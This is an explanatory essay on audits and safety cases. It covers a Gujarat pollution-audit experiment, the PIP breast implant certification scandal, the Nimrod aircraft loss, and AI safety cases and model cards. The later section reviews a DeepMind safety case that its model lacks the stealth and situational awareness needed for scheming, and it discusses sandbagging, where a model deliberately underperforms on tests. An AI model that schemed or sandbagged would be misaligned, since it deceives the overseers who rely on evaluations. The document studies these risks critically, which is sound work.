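The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors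 earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

| | Old rules | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
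| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The colleges found more very clean chimneys, and more dirty ones, than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure a very low one.

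These results put an upper bound on how strongly a clean report could have indicated compliance. If auditors under the old rules passed every reading that really was within the limit, they must also have passed about 65% of the readings that weren't, so a clean report would have multiplied the odds of compliance by only about 1.5. If they ever reported a compliant reading as a violation, the multiplier was lower. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 7 for the reformed system. Both bounds assume that the repeat measurements match the pollution at the time of the audit, although a factory's pollution can change between visits.

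Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution with a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

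The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, who risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had records of violations.

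### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment compared factories under the old rules with factories that all got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and the possibility of repeat measurements, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Rechecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories could still choose whom to hire next year.

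The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else that affected only those factories at the start of that year could also explain the jump. The evidence about the rechecks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a measurement rechecked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

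Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations under the reformed one. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. It also means that someone judging a firm's report would have needed to know which system the firm was working under, even if they already knew its name, qualifications and licence.

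### A certificate for breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. To be sold in the European Union, the implants needed a CE mark, which declares that a product meets European requirements. That required the approval of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

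*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the dates of TÜV's certificates. In October 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, and later renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implants and certified the design on 15 March 2004. The file specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil.

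By that date PIP had been using an unapproved gel for about 17 months. TÜV may have judged the file correctly, but the file didn't describe what PIP was putting in many of its implants.

The French medicines regulator discovered the substitution during an inspection in March 2010. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. By late 2018, more than 18,000 of the roughly 30,000 affected women in France had done so. A court convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

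In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland describes its role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing the final products, though buyers took the CE mark to mean more. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation accepted that the mark inspires trust because its purpose is to ensure strict controls on manufacturing, even among people outside the EU, where it had no legal force. PIP's contracts with foreign distributors listed the mark as a feature of the product.

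### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* that she complained TÜV had visited PIP only eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts dismissed the claim, and a third asked the EU's highest court what European law required.

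The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also said that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

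A certifier could therefore meet its routine duties without ever testing an implant, and the evidence that should trigger a closer look may be in records it has no general duty to read.

In the French cases, TÜV's auditors had examined PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP deleted its orders of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but didn't falsify its orders of NuSil, the approved gel. The database showed that PIP bought no NuSil in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. Like the language models that accepted impossible statistics, the auditors had both numbers available but didn't compare them.

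TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, then work out how much PIP needed and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that this work made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. That argument seems fair for a small shortfall, but less so for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel. The judges also noted that TÜV could have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

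French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it responsible in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it two years later. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the Aix ruling and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). Meanwhile, the Aix court ruled against TÜV on a separate group of claims. According to its statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety. The Paris court also found TÜV at fault, but only from September 2006.

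In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault in both cases but objected to the dates from which the lower courts had held TÜV responsible. The Aix court had chosen April 2001, before PIP began using the unapproved gel. The Paris court had chosen 2006, although the purchasing records already justified a surprise visit in 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the unresolved questions, including the women's compensation in the Aix case, to a court in Lyon.

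TÜV Rheinland points out that criminal courts found it was a victim of PIP's fraud. That is consistent with the civil rulings, because a certifier can be careless and still have been deceived.

### Who pays, what they examine and who rechecks

People who rely on a third party should ask who pays it, what it looked at and whether anyone rechecks its work. In the PIP case, all three answers were reasons for caution.

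PIP was the certifier's customer. TÜV's French subsidiary, which carried out or took part in the audits, had done business with PIP since 1997. According to the Cour de cassation, the subsidiary grew closer to PIP, managed its commercial relations with the German certifier and set the certifier's fee. Its auditors found repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

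Who pays may matter in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

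Changing who paid the auditors would not have been enough to expose PIP. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a publicly funded certifier making the same announced visits could also have missed it. Besides auditors' independence, it matters what they examine and whether the company can prepare for it. Buyers would have learned more from being told that TÜV had reviewed PIP's procedures without testing the implants than from being told that TÜV was a third party.

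In Gujarat, hardly anyone rechecked the auditors' work under the old rules. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave most of them only a cursory review. Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, but this penalty probably did little to deter them if nobody was likely to discover the false reports.

In March 2010, the French regulator took two days to find the fraud at PIP that TÜV had missed for years. TÜV had carried out 13 audits by then, although the earliest took place before the fraud began. The regulator also had a better reason to look. TÜV told the court that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants was about average until 2007, and that the regulator noticed an increase only at the end of 2009.

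### The case for imperfect audits

Neither case shows that ordinary audits are useless. Every factory in the Gujarat study was supposed to submit an audit, so the experiment can't show how much they would have polluted without audits. Even under the old rules, auditors reported about 15% of readings as over the limit. Some firms also seem to have valued their reputations. A related study by Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices.

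The reformed audits deterred pollution, but they depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories in the study. If it had never punished anyone, honest audit reports would probably have changed much less.

Full inspection can be expensive or impossible. A certifier can't test the gel in every implant, because taking a sample ruins the implant. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including equipment to reduce pollution, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call these figures "far from definitive", partly because their estimate of the cost of cutting pollution is incomplete.

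Rechecking a random sample is a cheaper way to keep auditors honest. Suppose a team invents its figures for 15 factories, the most it may audit in a year, and each factory has a 20% chance of a repeat visit. The chance that all 15 escape a repeat visit is about 3.5% (0.8^15). A team that invents figures for only one factory has an 80% chance of escaping, so sampling is much better at catching habitual cheats than occasional ones. Sampling also depends on the recheckers staying honest. Duflo and colleagues measured the results over only two years, and they warn that the colleges doing the rechecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

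## Safety cases under inquiry and outside review

The engineers in Gujarat could recheck an auditor's figure by going back to the same chimney, but nobody can measure in advance whether an aircraft will catch fire in the next twenty years. For dangers like that, engineers test what they can and then write a safety case to connect the results to the conclusion that the system is safe. Because a safety case has so many parts, readers can easily miss one that nobody tested.

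### Claims, argument and evidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the modern safety case approach to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee had noticed that companies followed detailed safety rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Under the safety case approach, a company must find its own hazards, decide how to control them and explain why the controls are good enough.

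The writers usually start with one top-level claim and keep dividing it into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the top claim would be true if the sub-claims were. In an invented case for a warehouse robot that carries boxes, the top claim might be that the robot won't seriously injure anyone who works there. The argument would be that its makers looked for every way the robot could seriously injure a worker, found two, and controlled both.

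| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before it hits a person | It stopped in time in all 300 trials with a dummy |
| A battery fire can't spread beyond the robot | Engineers set fire to the batteries of five robots, and the casing contained every fire |
| The robot has no other serious hazards | A leading robotics institute has reviewed the list of hazards |

The first two rows describe checks, because the robot could have hit the dummy and the fire could have burned through the casing. These checks may still be too weak to support the top claim. A robot that fails to stop once in every 100 encounters has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If it meets workers 100 times a day, it would hit one about once a day. The dummy may also have stood upright in every trial, while real workers crouch to pick things up.

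The third row reports an endorsement. The institute's engineers may have spent a week writing their own list of hazards before comparing it with the makers' list, which would be a good way to find omissions. Or they may have read the makers' list quickly and had no comments. The word "reviewed" could describe either. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, where all three pieces of evidence would sit in the same kind of box. The top claim depends on the third row as much as on the others, since tests of two known hazards can't reveal one that nobody listed.

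The makers could repair the third row by replacing the institute's name with a description of what its engineers did. If that leaves the row empty, they had no evidence for the sub-claim.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). A training company has reposted the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger came from design flaws that the manufacturers had introduced in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

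Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a company formerly part of the ministry, acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The percentages can't be added because the groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, H73 on the list, was in both. BAE deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open, and at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the job was done. The project team then settled the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

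QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting and never clarified its own role. The project team hadn't read the reports carefully either, and it failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case properly. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Haddon-Cave complained that QinetiQ had not acted as the ministry's independent "conscience".

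QinetiQ's signature had a likelihood ratio of about 1, because people who haven't read a report are hardly more likely to sign a good one than a bad one. Yet anyone who went by the signatures would have thought that a manufacturer, its customer and an independent adviser were all satisfied. The signature may even have done harm, because staff who believe an independent adviser is checking the work have less reason to check it themselves.

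Apart from the reports, the people involved were also confident because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Thirty years of flying is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and that record came from when the aircraft was younger. In November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

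In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that BAE also said the cause of the accident would never finally be determined. This claim has some merit. Investigators took photographs and recovered recording equipment, but nearby enemy forces cut short their work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave's view that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is therefore a judgement, but a persuasive one, because BAE had already listed the hazard and only needed to finish assessing it.

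Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Pennington judged it independent anyway, because of its conclusions and because it named the people it held responsible. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave called it "fundamentally lax and compliant".

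### Audits of paperwork

Haddon-Cave (2017) added more details in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. BAE had charged several hundred thousand pounds. The ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write it, and very few there knew it existed.

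Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. TÜV Rheinland's auditors similarly examined procedures at PIP while the company changed the gel.

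Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. These writers would be less independent, but they would know where the fuel leaked. Outsiders are more useful for criticizing a safety case than for writing it. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming from the start that the system was safe.

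The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of renaming them "risk cases".

### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and didn't ask what might make it unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a similar worry in a 2011 paper on safety cases. People trying to prove a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of the method but take this one seriously.

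One remedy is to give reviewers a list of mistakes to look for, such as the taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments that William Greenwell and colleagues published in 2006. In the warehouse robot's safety case, accepting the hazard list because a famous institute approved it would be an appeal to authority. Concluding that no third hazard exists because nobody has found one would be an argument from ignorance, unless somebody had looked hard. But a list of fallacies only helps reviewers catch bad reasoning, so they could miss a false statement that H73 is tolerable if the rest of the argument follows logically from it.

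Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires writers and reviewers to search for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. A reviewer with a vague worry attaches it to the relevant step as a doubt. Somebody investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific objection, such as "the robot's sensor can't detect a person who is crouching". The robot's makers can respond by repeating the trials with a crouching dummy. If the robot fails, they have to change it, limit where it works, or openly accept the remaining risk.

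*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) argues that a compelling justification must be indefeasible, which in practice means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The Nimrod's safety case was unfinished by that standard, since every open hazard was an unanswered objection. However, the method can't help if the reviewers don't read the case, and it can only address doubts that somebody thinks of.

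### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker facing hundreds of claims may want a single figure for how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for calculating such a figure. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used other formal theories of belief and uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. They published a journal version of the study in 2017.

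Graydon and Holloway looked for an example in which each technique, taken separately, gave an implausible answer, and they found one for nine of the twelve. The other three didn't pass the test either, because two came without a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third came with an unsuitable one.

One common fault was that a technique could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. For example, suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards, and the analyst is fully confident that 19 are under control but has no evidence about the last. A simple average gives 95% confidence that the hazards are under control, which is absurd if the last hazard is fuel dripping on a hot duct.

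The developers of these techniques had rarely tested them. Most showed one example in which the answer looked sensible. Only two groups had collected data, and Graydon and Holloway found both efforts inadequate. The first group asked 31 master's students to assess arguments and compared their answers with the technique's results. The answers typically differed from the results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-point scale, about as much as a student's first and second answers to the same question differed from each other. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the technique.

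The second group presented its technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether using it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but they had no data on whether the technique's answers were right.

Researchers have since designed at least one method to withstand the counterexamples. Withstanding them is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the method's numbers are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with what later happened to many systems, which is hard because serious accidents are rare.

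### Whether safety cases work

The evidence that safety cases make systems safer is weak, and Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing the method, say so. The main study of the question, from 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues consider published accounts of big projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. Many engineers who write safety cases value them, but Habli and colleagues want engineers to say whether reports of the method's value are opinions or research findings, much as Schünemann and colleagues asked of doctors.

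In defense of safety cases, they point out that hardly anyone has measured the benefit of other safety activities either. The benefit of safety cases is hard to measure because companies keep them confidential and won't pay to develop the same system twice with different methods. They also argue that a fair test would compare safety cases with an alternative, such as detailed rules for each industry, and that nobody has good evidence that the alternative works better. Writing a safety case may also help engineers understand their system, and researchers could look for that effect without waiting for accidents.

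Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a table of hazards, and the records that the aviation software standard requires. Researchers would measure how well the engineers understood the software's failures, then count safety incidents over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but would reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. They acknowledge that the study would be expensive and don't report having run it.

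These replies are good reasons not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of failure, but they don't supply the missing evidence. The Nimrod example doesn't settle the question either. It shows what a badly made safety case can conceal, but the man who exposed its flaws still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that a developer might make for the safety of an advanced AI system. The developer could argue that the system was unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause one. For systems too powerful for people to assess, they considered a further argument, that people could defer to credible AI advisers that judged the system safe.

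Deference uses an endorsement in place of the usual evidence. Hardwig's argument would allow this if the advisers had investigated the system and people had good reason to believe them. The second condition is harder to meet. People could test the advisers on questions with known answers, but a good record on those wouldn't show that the advisers were reliable about catastrophes that had never happened, or honest about systems like themselves. Agreement among copies of the same adviser would add little, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's disciples.

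The other kinds of argument have had more practical influence. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute built on Clymer's categories in its own outline arguments, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case's top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the case using Assurance 2.0.

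DeepMind first argued that a misaligned AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking either is enough to prevent it.

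Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out how an AI inside Google might cause serious harm, read the literature DeepMind cited, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the original. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

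The reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers didn't receive a description of the system and its surroundings, a hazard analysis, or details of who would use and supervise the model. If DeepMind had such documents, it hadn't published them with the case.

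#### An unclear claim

Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell what decision the safety case was meant to support. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it mattered for the release. But DeepMind's safety policy described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been only research.

DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and had written elsewhere that society should set the threshold. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Android and Gmail. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that Google might connect to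 it.

DeepMind expected the case to hold into the near future. But situational awareness and the planning skills that stealth requires also make an AI more useful, so DeepMind was presumably working to improve them. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would show that the case no longer held. Their paper appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case.

#### Labels in place of evidence

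DeepMind supported the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness with evidence labelled "expert consensus". Barrett and colleagues looked up the two sources it cited for this, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. They found that the sources supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The sources didn't establish that "basic" awareness was the right minimum.

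Even if the experts had agreed with DeepMind's claim, their agreement would have been only an endorsement. They could not have known it from past cases, since no AI had ever caused severe harm by scheming. Their reasoning might still be good, but then it belongs in the safety case, where a reviewer can look for its flaws.

DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat model, only a short paragraph asserting that supervision had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. That may be true, but the paragraph contained less evidence than the label described.

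The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not exceptional stealth.

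The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half their own $1 billion threshold. Both events were mistakes, so neither directly shows how easily a saboteur would escape notice. The CrowdStrike example still weakens DeepMind's claim. If one careless update can get through ordinary controls and do that much harm, a saboteur might only need to make a deliberate error look careless.

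#### What the tests supported

Barrett and colleagues judged the test results by whether they would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence.

| Ability | Support for a claim about DeepMind's tests | Support for a claim about real use |
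|---|---|---|
| Stealth at top human level | Moderate that the model doesn't reliably show it on these tasks | Weak that the model lacks it |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested | Weak that the model lacks it |

The columns differ in scope. DeepMind had tested what the model did on particular tasks, but the safety case needed a conclusion about what it could do elsewhere, perhaps with better tools and more information. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. Proof is a lot to ask, but the objection is serious here because a model that was good at stealth might well hide that ability.

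In the second counter-case, the reviewers attacked the comparison between an AI and a human employee. An AI can work faster than its supervisors can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. In the third, they argued that tests of the product can't justify a high-risk deployment unless the developer also shows that its organisation and procedures are sound. Haddon-Cave made the opposite complaint, that auditors looked only at procedures. These complaints are compatible, since someone can inspect a company's procedures carefully and never test its product, or the reverse.

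#### How much weight the review deserves

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and its tests, and described the case as unusually open about its structure and possible weaknesses. They didn't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they weren't sure DeepMind had used it for one. If it was a research paper, some gaps, such as the missing details about staff and supervision, are much easier to excuse.

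Reviewers who set out to find faults in a long document will nearly always find some, so the number of objections shows little. Each objection has to be judged separately. Those about definitions and citations are the easiest to judge, because any reader can open DeepMind's paper and check whether it defines "severe harm" or whether its sources support a consensus.

The reviewers also had an interest in their conclusion that Assurance 2.0 helped them find important problems, because Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to create Assurance 2.0. They didn't compare it with another method. They had already found many of the problems in their first, unstructured reading, and the more experienced members found more of them. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from six informed people reading the document closely, which the Nimrod's adviser had not done.

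### A borrowed name

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of AI safety cases. AI researchers justify the method by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that justification doesn't hold if they adopt the name and leave out most of the techniques.

Feakins and colleagues consider timing the biggest difference between safety cases in older industries and those for AI. In the older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start to design a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Engineers also test the engines, for example by simulating collisions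 with birds, but testing is only one of many steps. An AI developer could similarly record how it chose its training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

They also found faults in particular arguments. In one outline, researchers placed evidence directly under the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was enough. In another paper, researchers suggested turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, although British regulators had adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules.

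Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth having. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that they have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But they share the worry that a safety case can become a document whose only function is to confirm a decision, a problem they call "paper safety".

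Their main argument is right about the borrowed reputation, but that reputation is less secure than it sounds. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that called the evidence for safety cases weak. An AI developer that copied aviation's methods faithfully would be adopting a practice that experienced engineers recommend but nobody has properly tested. The comparison with engines also has limits. Engineers can calculate the stress on a fan blade, but AI developers can't yet predict in the same way what a change in training will do to a model. They have to rely more on tests of the finished product, so it is more important for them to state exactly what they tested and which conclusions depend on judgement.

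## What model cards and system cards say about who tested what

Most of what outsiders learn about AI developers' safety tests comes from the model cards and system cards that the developers publish. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 for a narrower purpose. A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failures on particular groups of people, so they wanted developers to publish a short document with each model, breaking the figure down by group. One of their two example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for younger and older men and women. They also asked developers to state the model's intended uses, the data used in the tests and any known limits.

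A model is usually only one part of a product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's engine and credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risks arise from the whole system and not from the model alone. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how products such as the Facebook feed choose what to show. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card" for long technical reports on dangerous abilities and safety tests. Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes", and Google still calls its documents model cards.

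A product may also have several versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos therefore shows more of what the model can do than a test of Fable, but less of what the public can get from it.

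Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic promises to state throughout which configuration it tested. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. The difference matters because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

### Outsiders' findings in a developer's card

The developer writes the card, including any description of an outsider's work. In the summary of the 5.1 card, Anthropic judges the risk from automated AI research to be low and adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge about earlier models. Where METR used Anthropic's scores, its agreement is not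 a second measurement and can't reveal a mistake in them.

Developers can also misreport what outsiders found. In April 2026, a day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. In June, two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic added a note that the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the biology tests, which the card had not previously disclosed.

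These corrections are small, and Anthropic lists them at the front of each card. Someone who saved the first version may still be quoting the mistakes.

### Counting what developers disclose

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of which standard sections developers had filled in on 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers were most likely to describe how they had trained a model and much less likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Those cards are now several years old, but newer studies have found similar gaps.

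*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers searched the model cards for keywords drawn from a US government list of AI risks. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Keywords about information security appeared for 288 models, those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and those about harmful bias for 183.

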